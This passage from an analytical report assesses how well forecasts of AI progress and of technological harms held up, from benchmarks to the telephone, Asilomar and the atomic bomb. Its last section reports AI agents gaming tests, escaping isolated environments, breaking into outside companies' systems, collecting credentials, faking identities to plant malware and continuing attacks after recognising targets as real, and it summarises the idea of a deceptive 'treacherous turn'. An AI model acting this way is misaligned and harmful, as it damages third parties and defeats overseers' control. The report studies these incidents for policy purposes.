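Even if forecasters are usually too slow, officials would struggle to know how far to move the forecast dates forward, because the size of the error has varied widely. In the 2021 contest, the MATH score rose about seven times as many points as forecasters had expected. In the 2025 survey, the Cybench score rose 1.7 times as much as expected, FrontierMath rose almost exactly as expected, and SWE-bench rose about 0.8 times as much. Applying a correction based on the 2021 contest to the 2025 survey would have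 made its forecasts far worse.

The number of independent observations is also smaller than it seems. Alexander says that top forecasters have underestimated AI every year, but also that some experts doubt there is a real problem. If one fast year makes fifty forecasts too low, they are better counted as one miss than as fifty. Forecasters with no bias would still be too low five years in a row about one time in 32. Five such years would suggest a bias, but the benchmark forecasts for 2025 were mostly good, so the run was not unbroken.

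Correcting the reasoning is more promising. Todd traces his forecasting errors to two mistakes. At the start of 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. The same amount of progress that raises one model's score from 2% to 4% will raise another's from 10% to about 20%, but he had expected something closer to 12%. Todd says he had fixed both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

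Fixing the scale should help with any new test. The other lesson, to trust the recent trend, works only while the trend continues. It would have misled people forecasting the price of green hydrogen, and it would fail if AI progress slowed to its earlier rate.

An official can use the forecasts as bounds without correcting them precisely, taking the superforecasters' median date for a dangerous capability as a late estimate and the date from *AI 2027* or a company leader as an early one. Suppose the early forecast is 24 months. At 65 to 75% of the predicted pace, the capability would arrive in 32 to 37 months, so a safeguard that takes three years to build would be ready at about the same time or a few months late. She should start now even if the superforecasters say ten years, unless a small chance of early arrival can't justify the safeguard's cost. Averaging the two dates would leave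 her unprepared if the early one is right.

### From benchmark scores to risk

How well a person predicted results on the MATH test may not show whether they are right about the danger from AI. Participants in the 2022 tournament also estimated long-range risks, including human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their views on any of these risks. Similarly, in Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later.

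In these results, forecasters' accuracy on resolved questions does little to show whose forecasts of catastrophe to believe. The results are also weak evidence, because only a few of the tournament's resolved questions concerned AI. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

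Errors in benchmark forecasts matter more for risks where lack of ability is the main obstacle. If only a lack of skill stops criminals from attacking hospitals, a forecast that puts AI hacking ability two years too late will probably put the attacks about two years too late as well. If criminals hold back because they already make enough money by easier methods, the same error may hardly matter. Forecasters were badly wrong about what AI could do in mathematics but right that GDP would barely move, so an error about ability does not always lead to a similar error about its effects.

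AI revenue, however, measures what customers will pay for, and it grew even faster than the enthusiasts in Epoch AI's survey expected, so forecasting errors were not confined to artificial tests. A forecaster who looked only at GDP would have missed this growth, because sales can grow very quickly from a small base without showing up in national statistics.

The choice of questions may explain the pattern. Forecasts may be most likely to look slow on benchmarks, because researchers usually design a benchmark so that current models fail it but later ones might pass, and developers then work to raise their scores. Epoch AI notes that some employees' job is to improve results on SWE-bench. An analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found evidence for this explanation in an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks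 but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of publications, and to a lesser extent economic measures. If the organisers had asked only about those other measures, people might now think that forecasters overestimate AI progress.

Question choice explains less of what happened later. The list of Millennium Prize Problems dates from 2000, so nobody chose them with AI in mind. Forecasters also underestimated revenue, an economic measure, by about half in 2025. Question choice probably exaggerated the early misses, and progress since 2024 has probably been faster than most people expected on many kinds of measure.

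### AI systems as forecasters

Governments that distrust human forecasters can now consult AI systems instead. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in October 2025 that superforecasters were still more accurate than the best model they had tested. They noted that the statistician Nate Silver had predicted this lead would last 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen had predicted one or two.

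Cowen's guess was much better. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer find a statistically significant difference between superforecasters and several AI systems on ForecastBench, its continuing test of forecasts about real events. Half of the test's questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The leading system, built by the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines forecasts from several models.

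Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result. The company sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are serious. The human forecasts on ForecastBench date from July 2024, so the institute has to estimate how well people would do on today's questions. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and update often. On market questions, the AI systems are given the market price and may be copying it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

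In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) tested whether 527 ForecastBench entrants could beat the market price they were given. None reliably did, after a correction for the number of entrants. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Copying the price may therefore explain why AI systems do well on these questions, but the superforecasters, who serve as the human benchmark, did not clearly improve on it either.

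Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having professionals and AI systems answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that professionals took the top four individual places, but that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be luck. A year earlier the professional team had led by 20 points. De Neufville, a forecaster who had written in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people, changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

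Even this came sooner than some forecasts had projected. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of Metaculus's work up to May, used a linear trend to project that AI systems answering from a single prompt would overtake professionals around June 2027. The systems that reached parity in the summer were more elaborate. A projection from ForecastBench's data had put parity on that benchmark at November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute announced parity four months before the central date, well within the range.

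To be useful for AI policy, this skill must extend beyond short-range questions about ordinary events. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-range and rich in data, and that the longer-range ones are still open. An AI system forecasting AI in 2035 would have no recent price to rely on and few similar cases to learn from. Nobody has shown that it would do better than people, though there is no reason to think it would do worse.

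AI systems also tend to underestimate AI progress. According to Alexander, top AI forecasters as well as human ones gave the 5% chance that a Millennium problem would be solved in 2026. AI systems learn from what people have written, so if most people expect slow progress, the systems will probably forecast it too.

Policy also depends on conditional forecasts, such as the probability of an attack with and without a government safeguard. About a year before Alexander's essay, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters. AI systems do have a practical advantage over prediction markets, because they can answer as many conditional questions as officials ask. Markets have to refund bets when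 the condition is not met, and few people want to place such bets.

A correct conditional forecast can still mislead an official who wants to know what effect a safeguard would have. Governments are more likely to build safeguards when they expect attacks, so attacks may be more common where a safeguard exists, even if it works well. One approach is to ask for forecasts under every combination of the other relevant factors, then compare cases that differ only in the safeguard. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a team of people but manageable for an AI system. At least one company does something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works.

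Such forecasts are hard to check because history happens only once. The institute is therefore using *Freeciv*, a free strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times to see what the decision caused, then compare that with the AI's causal forecasts. A game is far simpler than a country, so a good result would only be a first step, but it could show whether AI systems confuse what a policy causes with what tends to accompany it.

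## How well earlier technologies and their harms were foreseen

People have been scoring forecasts of modern AI for only about five years, so evidence on how well forecasts hold up over 10 or 30 years has to come from other technologies. Four large studies have graded about 900 old forecasts, most of them about technology. The success rates range from 14% to 76%, partly because the researchers disagreed about what counts as a success.

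### Four sets of grades

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright had eight experts grade the list for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). Luke Muehlhauser, who researched long-range forecasting for Open Philanthropy, explains that the experts used a five-point scale with "Bingo" at the top and "Okay" second. An item counted as correct if its average grade was at least "Okay", and about 45% of the items met this standard. The highest-graded items included the pervasive use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts to people's homes, while the lowest-graded included months-long human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

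About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than about half in every other field. Albright thinks this is because computing power was already rising, and its cost already falling, in 1967. Both trends continued for decades.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. If they gave each item a 90% chance, their average Brier score was about 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Muehlhauser concedes that their wording is ambiguous. But they also gave roughly even odds to a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations, so they must have been much surer of the main hundred. A government could have used their list as a set of possibilities to watch, but would have made poor decisions if it had relied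 on their confidence.

Forecasts about computing were also the most accurate in a study of military forecasts. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), by two officials of the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. The forecasts came from five sources, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded them from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

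This score is high, but the standard was lenient. A forecast counted as entirely true if a working prototype had passed its tests anywhere, even if no army had bought it. Kott and Perconti chose this standard because armies often wait for a war before they adopt a new weapon. They also left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which would matter most to a government worried about catastrophes. And they didn't count technologies that nobody had forecast, although they consider such misses just as serious as false predictions. They described the accuracy as "76% or better" in a 2025 paper for the NATO Defense College, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*

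In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) tested 300 forecasts much more strictly, because they also graded the date. A forecast succeeded only if its date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast interval, so an event predicted in 1990 for the year 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. According to Kott and Perconti, 38 to 39% of the forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, compared with 14% of the longer ones. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. A hospital official might therefore ask experts which dangers to prepare for and use measured trends to decide how soon.

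Open Philanthropy then paid the same research company to test long-range forecasts in more fields. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covered 769 forecasts from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000, including *The Year 2000* and the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth*. The researchers could establish the outcomes of 435 forecasts. About 35% of these succeeded under the 30% rule. The rate was 41% for population, 37% for technology and 18% for the economy.

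The technology figure is hard to reconcile with the earlier study's. Both studies applied the 30% rule to technology forecasts at least ten years ahead, but one found a success rate of 14% and the other 37%. Choosing different documents is apparently enough to more than double the success rate.

Mullins also found that forecasts for more than 20 years ahead succeeded about as often as those for 10 years ahead, but the rule for success allows larger errors in longer forecasts. A 10-year forecast can be off by three years in either direction and still count as a success, and a 30-year forecast can be off by nine. If the official needs three years to build her safeguard, a "successful" 30-year forecast could still be wrong by three times that long.

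After Mullins removed outliers, forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded 49% of the time and expert forecasts only 17%. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, so the low score may reflect that report rather than expert forecasting in general. Mullins also concludes that every method beat an uninformed guess, which she calculates would succeed 21% of the time, but the experts scored below that. She tested only whether there was strong evidence that they did worse than guessing, and finding none among so few forecasts doesn't show that they did better.

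### How far to trust the grades

Muehlhauser commissioned that study and still found it hard to learn much from it. In a review for Open Philanthropy, he gives several reasons, starting with the vague wording of some forecasts. A 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to check, but a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is not, because nobody specified how accurate they had to be. Another 1964 forecast was that a central data store would have "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which the internet met that description might depend on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions.

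Forecasters also rarely stated probabilities, so nobody can tell whether they were calibrated. Often nobody planned to check the forecasts, which gave forecasters little reason to be careful. Without a baseline, a high score may only mean that the questions were easy.

One small study allows a rough comparison with chance. Kott and Perconti describe 18 forecasts about mental health care made in 1981, half of them that something would happen by 2011 and half that it would not. Thirteen were right. Coin tosses would do at least that well only about 5% of the time, so the forecasters probably knew something, but we can't conclude much about forecasting in general from 18 forecasts in one field.

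The programmer Dan Luu graded well-known futurists much more harshly, by taking what they wrote literally. The inventor Ray Kurzweil claims to be right 86% of the time, but Luu counted 4 correct predictions out of 59, or 7%. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business author Patrick Dixon 10%. The software engineer Steve Yegge, who made nine predictions about his own industry in 2004, got 50%. Luu thinks Yegge did better because he knew his subject in depth, while most of the futurists knew theirs only superficially. That is plausible, but Luu picked Yegge because he remembered him as a good predictor, and he admits this could bias the comparison.

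Some of the gap between 7% and 86% comes from how the scores were calculated. In one earlier exercise, volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 on a scale from true to false. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, reported that 12% were true, a figure obtained by adding up all the individual votes. Luu instead averaged the votes on each prediction and found that only 3 of the 105 were rated "true". Leaving out near misses also raises a score. A futurist with 20 clear hits, 20 clear misses and 60 near misses would score 50% if the grader ignored the near misses and 20% if the grader counted them as wrong.

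A forecast that gets the date slightly wrong can still be useful, depending on what it is for. Suppose someone had predicted large-scale AI-aided hacking for 2024 and it arrived in 2026. The forecast would still have helped a hospital that started preparing in 2022, but not an investor who had bet on the year.

Luu's examples also show the limits of Albright's explanation. Kurzweil, too, based almost all his predictions on trends. In 2001 he wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. Luu points out that the actual rise was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. Kurzweil overstated the trend and assumed without good reason that it would speed up. Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts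 came true because the trends they relied on were real and something kept driving them.

### From devices to effects

These studies mostly measure whether a device or an ability arrived. Forecasters seem to be worse at predicting what people will do with it. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in those years with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself. Experts in a subject were no better at predicting it than anyone else, which conflicts with Luu's view that deep knowledge helps.

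*Futurism's Track Record*, a LessWrong post based on its author's reading of many old predictions, reaches a similar conclusion less formally. Futurists seemed fairly good at judging what would become technically possible, though often too optimistic about dates. They showed little ability to foresee long-term social consequences or which inventions would sell. One commenter gives the example of airships. Writers expected them to capture cities and sink navies, but airships turned out to be too fragile and too easily slowed by the wind.

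Dixon made the same kind of mistake about telephones in 1998. According to Luu, Dixon was roughly right that phone lines would get cheaper, and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. He also expected mobile phones to spread quickly, but didn't notice that people with mobile phones would have little use for extra lines.

Futurists also tend to see only the good or only the bad. Several on Luu's list predicted that factories would receive their parts just in time, with little held in stock. None mentioned that this system would be fragile, as many industries discovered during the Covid-19 pandemic.

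The biologist Paul Ehrlich made the opposite error. He opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) with the claim that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. When this didn't happen, he changed the text to "the 1970s and 1980s". Ehrlich named a kind of harm (famine), a mechanism (population outgrowing the food supply) and some particulars (the decade and the number of deaths). Famine was already familiar, so naming it took no special foresight. He was wrong about the harder question of whether food production would keep up.

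### The telephone

In 1878, two years after he patented the telephone, Alexander Graham Bell wrote to investors about how people would use it. He imagined wires running from homes and shops to a central office, and other wires joining the central offices of different cities. This was an excellent forecast of the device and its network, but forecasts of the telephone's effects on society were much more mixed.

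The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool collected these forecasts and compared them with events in *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983). Journalists and reformers predicted that the telephone would defeat crime, but neither the developers of the telephone system nor experts in law enforcement agreed. The forecasters were right that telephones would affect crime, since a victim can call the police within seconds. But they missed that criminals could also use telephones to organise and to defraud people they had never met.

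According to Elon University's summary of de Sola Pool's findings, people in the late nineteenth century raved about the telephone's benefits and complained about the drawbacks they expected. With so many hopes and fears, some will come true by luck, so a fair judgement of how well people foresaw the telephone's harms has to count the wrong warnings as well as the correct ones.

*The manifold problems of technology forecasting* lists wireless telephony among the technologies whose success surprised even some of their inventors and promoters, although people had been using telephones for about a century by then.

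### Recombinant DNA

In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. They planned to put the combined DNA into living bacteria, but Berg stopped after another scientist, Bob Pollack, raised concerns.

Katja Grace (2015), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, gives the rest of this history in a case study, *The Asilomar Conference*. In 1973 a new method made such experiments much easier and allowed scientists to combine DNA from any two organisms. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists to pause some of the experiments. Everyone complied, including those who disagreed. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California, ended the pause and drew up safety rules. The US National Institutes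 of Health then required the scientists it funded to follow the rules.

The scientists at Asilomar worried about a specific harm, the escape of a new and dangerous organism from a laboratory. They also named specific mechanisms, which were gut bacteria that cause cancer, gut bacteria that digest plant fibre, and microbes that resist drugs. They made these forecasts early enough to act on, before anyone had been hurt.

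The feared epidemic of cancer-causing gut bacteria never came. The rules may have prevented it, but they became less strict as scientists learned more, and by 2015 they placed few limits on this research. If the danger had been as large as some people feared, relaxing the rules should have led to accidents. Scientists also later found that DNA often moves between species in nature, so the new organisms were less unusual than they had seemed in 1975. The forecast probably overstated the risk, though it was reasonable given what people knew then.

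Asilomar is still a fairly good example of a policy based on an uncertain forecast. The pause of about seven months delayed some promising research, but nobody had to give it up for good, and the scientists used the time to study the danger and agree on precautions. They could then loosen the rules when the danger turned out to be smaller than feared. Some of the precautions would have been worth having anyway. Berg later named improved laboratory safety as one of the conference's most important results.

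A list of foreseen harms depends partly on what its authors are willing to discuss. The organisers deliberately excluded two subjects that worried other people at the time, the genetic engineering of humans and biological weapons. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, later told Grace that natural organisms were still more promising as weapons than artificial ones, but the scientists could not have known that in 1975.

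Respected scientists also disagreed about the risks they did discuss. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, signed the letter asking for a pause but soon changed his mind. At the end of the conference, he and two other current or future Nobel laureates voted against the organisers' document. An official who wanted to follow the experts in 1975 would have had to choose between them.

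### The atomic bomb

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard is the most famous example of someone who foresaw a new weapon. AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI might affect the world, reports that by 1934 he had patented the nuclear chain reaction and expected that people could use it to make explosives. The first atomic bombs exploded eleven years later.

MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that people had cited Szilard as having predicted a disruptive technology years ahead and acted successfully to reduce the risk. Grace wrote a second case study to check this claim. Szilard's prediction is more impressive than his action, because he identified both the kind of harm, a weapon far more powerful than any before it, and a good part of the mechanism. A neutron would split or transform an atom, releasing more neutrons that would do the same to other atoms.

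Szilard didn't know in 1934 which element would work. Scientists didn't learn until the end of 1938 that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them, and after that many physicists could see that a bomb might be possible. This fits the distinction between the content of a discovery and the performance it brings. Szilard couldn't have described uranium fission before anyone had observed it, but he could see what such a discovery would allow. He could see this only because James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in 1932, so a forecaster in 1900 could not have foreseen it.

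Szilard's attempts to reduce the danger had mixed results. He tried to keep the idea secret through his patent, although patents usually make inventions public. Grace asked the historian about this in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*. Szilard offered the patent to the British War Office, which agreed by 1936 to keep it secret. But this could not stop physicists elsewhere from making the same discovery.

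Szilard was also wrong about which country would get the bomb first. According to Physics World, he feared that Germany might be building one and persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt. The letter, dated 2 August 1939, eventually led to the Manhattan Project. Germany never came close to building a bomb, and the United States dropped two on Japan. Szilard later opposed the use of nuclear weapons, but he had helped to create them because he expected Germany to get them first. A person can be right about what a threat will be and how it will work, and still act on a mistaken guess about who will pose it.

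### Counting false alarms

Critics of precaution say that governments often act on false warnings. Hansen and Tickner tested this claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a 2013 European Environment Agency report. They searched the literature, interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm about health or the environment.

They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a government had regulated the supposed danger and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the danger didn't exist. Four cases qualified:

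- the American response to swine flu in 1976
- restrictions on the sweetener saccharin
- restrictions on irradiated food
- measures against a blight that attacked maize

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks. For another third, the evidence was still too uncertain to decide. Most of the rest were alarms that no government had acted on, or cases where reducing one risk had increased another.

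Hansen and Tickner's evidence does not fully support their conclusion that false alarms are rare and that the fear of them is misplaced, because the share of false alarms depends heavily on how they sorted the cases. They counted four of 88 cases as false alarms, or about 5%. Among only the settled cases, meaning the real risks and the false alarms, the share is about 12%. If every undecided case eventually proved harmless, it would be about 38%.

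Their standard of proof favours the people who raise alarms. They put the health risk of mobile phones among the undecided cases, although most of the reviews they cite had found no likely danger from less than ten years of use. They classed the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism as an "unregulated alarm" because no government had acted on it. That follows from their definition, but the claim was false, and it did a lot of harm without leading to regulation, by frightening many parents away from a useful vaccine.

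Hansen and Tickner were also generous in counting acid rain, which critics had called a false alarm, as a real risk. They did so because an American government programme found damage to some sensitive mountain forests, but the same programme found no known damage to most forests. Sorting warnings into "real" and "false" doesn't show when a warning was right about the kind of harm but exaggerated its size.

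On the other hand, many of the 88 cases came from books by critics of regulation, who had reason to choose their best examples. If about a third of those examples were real dangers, the critics' general claim looks weak. We still can't tell from the count what share of all warnings are false, because the 88 cases aren't a random sample.

For an official, the share of false alarms matters less than the expense and harm of responding to them. With the $1 billion safeguard against a $50 billion cyberattack, she could respond to 49 false alarms for every real one and still break even. If a safeguard does harm when the threat isn't real, she could accept far fewer. For example, the 1976 response to swine flu led to some deaths, and an epidemic never came.

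### Which level of detail people foresaw

The table compares the forecasts of harm or social effect in this section at the three levels of detail.

| Case | Kind | Mechanism | Particulars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone and crime | Saw a link with crime, but only the benefit | Missed that criminals would use telephones too | None given |
| Famine (Ehrlich) | Named, but already familiar | Population did not outgrow food as he predicted | Wrong about the decade and the number of deaths |
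| Recombinant DNA | Named before anyone was hurt | Named in detail, but the feared epidemic never came | None to check |
| Atomic bomb | Named by 1934 | Chain reaction named by 1934, uranium fission known from the end of 1938 | Wrong about which country would build it |

Forecasters were best at predicting the kind of harm a technology could cause and worst at predicting the particulars. They could describe how the harm would happen once scientists had made the main discovery, and sometimes slightly earlier. They did so for recombinant DNA almost as soon as the technique existed, and for the atomic bomb about a decade before anyone could build one. That much warning would be enough to put many safeguards in place. But identifying a harm was much easier than judging how likely or large it would be. Ehrlich and the scientists at Asilomar, for example, both overestimated the dangers they warned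 about.

Hindsight makes these forecasts look more useful than they were. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". An official who heard both Rutherford and Szilard in 1934 would have had good reasons to believe Rutherford. We remember Szilard because he was right, and have mostly forgotten the inventors who offered the War Office weapons that could never have worked. Somebody gave a correct warning, but the record doesn't show that anyone could have picked it out at the time.

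The choice of cases adds to the problem, because a handful of famous examples is not a random sample of new technologies. Grace studied Szilard because people already cited him as a success, and she studied Asilomar to learn about preparing for AI. Such cases are also rare. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* looked for private groups that had acted on their own to make a technology safer, and found only six cases that seemed somewhat similar to AI, including Szilard's circle and Asilomar.

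The way these studies chose their cases is an even bigger obstacle to testing whether analysts miss whole kinds of harm, as Carpenter and colleagues worry. Albright, Mullins, and Kott and Perconti all started with forecasts and checked what happened, so a harm that nobody forecast could not appear in their data. The European Environment Agency did study harms that governments had failed to prevent, but it concentrated on cases where somebody had given an early warning. To measure how often harms occur without warning, researchers would have to list the harms first, without knowing whether anyone had predicted them, and then search for earlier warnings. Air pollution from cars, which Collingridge thought nobody could have anticipated in 1908, would belong on that list. None of these studies used this method, so a government can't use them to estimate how many kinds of harm it should expect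 to miss.

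## How well the harms of AI were foreseen

We can also work backward from the harms of AI to check whether they were forecast. Researchers published warnings between 2014 and 2018, and by late 2026 enough harm had occurred to compare with them. Three influential sets of warnings named most of the kinds of harm discussed below and several of the mechanisms, but they gave almost no particulars and omitted at least one harm that now affects many people.

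### Three sets of warnings

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, wrote about AI systems far more capable than people. His main worry was that such a system would pursue a badly chosen goal with great skill. EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode* summarises the three ways he thought this could end in an existential catastrophe:

- In "perverse instantiation", the AI satisfies its goal in a way its makers never wanted. For example, it pleases its sponsor by turning him into a "grinning idiot".
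- In "infrastructure profusion", it converts much of the reachable universe into equipment for its goal.
- In "mind crime", it mistreats computer processes that matter morally, such as simulated minds.

Bostrom also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI hides its plan until it is too strong to stop. He thought human-level AI had a sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century but might come much sooner or much later, so almost no arrival date would have proved him wrong.

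Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, deliberately set superintelligence aside because they thought it led to imprecise speculation. They described five ways in which ordinary machine learning could cause accidents, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- **Side effects:** it knocks over a vase because that is quicker.
- **Reward hacking:** it earns its reward for seeing no mess by closing its eyes.
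- **Scalable oversight:** people can't inspect its work often enough, so it learns from cheap signs such as whether the user seems happy.
- **Safe exploration:** it tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** it takes habits from the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, considered only deliberate misuse of technology that existed or was plausible within five years. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, make new ones possible, and make attacks in general more effective, better targeted and harder to trace. They illustrated this with 19 types of misuse, from tailored scam emails to drone swarms, and said these were not "definitive forecasts".

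### Systems that game their goals

Reward hacking is the clearest example of a harm that was foreseen. In an early case, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to hit the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) refers to that game when explaining a much more serious case.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including one it never meant to release. It had reduced their safeguards to find out what they could do, and had tried to isolate them from the internet. The models reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They were looking for ways to pass the test, and nobody had told them to attack the company.

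Some of the tasks may have been impossible, since 93% of those the agents discussed with one another came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most of the agents had already found the required answer by cheating, but they believed the test would also check how they got it, so many kept attacking for days. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the extra effort did not help them.

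Amodei and colleagues predicted that reward hacking would become more common as AI agents and their environments became more complex. OpenAI reports that the hacks it sees have become more complex as its models have improved. During one training run behind the main model, attempts at elaborate cheating became more frequent, and the training then reinforced them. This fits the prediction, although nobody has counted reward hacks in comparable systems over the whole ten years.

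The mechanism has changed in one respect, since an AI can now have the relevant knowledge and still not act on it. The cleaning robot breaks the vase because nobody told it that vases matter. Some of OpenAI's agents, however, wrote in their reasoning that an attack on an outside company was probably unauthorised, and went ahead anyway.

### Agents that broke into real systems

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, about one in 23,500, a model gained access to an outside organisation's real systems. Three organisations were affected, and the two that Anthropic had contacted had not noticed the access.

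Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with the firm that provided the test environment, they did have access, and they mistook real companies for part of the exercise. Anthropic calls this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which models are given the wrong aims. That is a fair explanation of how the incidents began, but less so of how they continued. The oldest of the three models recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, and did not stop. The second suspected that its target was real but then convinced itself otherwise. Only the newest stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

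Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, had already found a gap in the 2016 list that helps to explain these events. They compared three of its five problems with real accidents and found that investigators mostly blamed people and organisations. In 2018, for example, an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona. The software had not identified her as a pedestrian. The company expected its software to make mistakes and employed a driver to catch them, but the driver was looking at a phone. Managers could check on drivers' behaviour but rarely did.

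The 2026 incidents have similar organisational causes. A team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how far the agents' communication had gone. Anthropic admits that it and its partner could have read their records more thoroughly. The 2016 list covers the models' part in these events well but offers little explanation of why nobody intervened sooner.

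Constantin (2026) reports in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* that OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed further escapes on the same day in August. One agent faked identities to plant malicious software, and another broke into a real website. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that the British evaluation involved agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models.

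Bostrom's warnings partly fit these events. He argued that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to acquire resources, because resources help with most goals. Some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the whole group. But Bostrom expected a dangerous AI to behave well while people could still stop it. These agents instead misbehaved during tests, got in each other's way and caused an outage that alerted the security team.

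### Fraud and software flaws

In 2018, Brundage and colleagues expected chatbots to win people's trust in long conversations and perhaps eventually to pose as another person in a video call. In February 2024, Hong Kong police described a case in which a finance worker had paid out about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated copies of his colleagues. The forecast was right about the kind of harm and how it would work. The word "eventually" was also sensible, since the case came slightly after the forecast's five-year window.

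Nobody can say how accurately the forecast predicted the scale of harm, because Brundage and colleagues gave no figures, and Bengio and colleagues report that systematic data on AI-aided scams, fraud and blackmail are still limited.

They also knew that people had already begun using AI to put others' faces into pornographic videos, but they discussed this mainly as an early warning that the public would stop trusting video evidence. Bengio and colleagues now list sexual images made without consent among the well-documented misuses of AI. The people shown suffer even if no one believes the images are real.

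In the 2018 scenario for software flaws, large companies start using AI to find flaws in their programs, and criminal gangs adopt the same methods a year or two later. The gangs infect hundreds of millions of old phones and household devices, and tens of millions of people each pay a ransom of €300.

In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) says the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. SC Media UK reported late that month that attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but there were no reports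 of mass attacks.

The predicted mechanism was right, but defenders used it before attackers did. Brundage and colleagues had recommended that defenders use AI to find flaws, and had pointed out that such a tool helps attackers and defenders alike.

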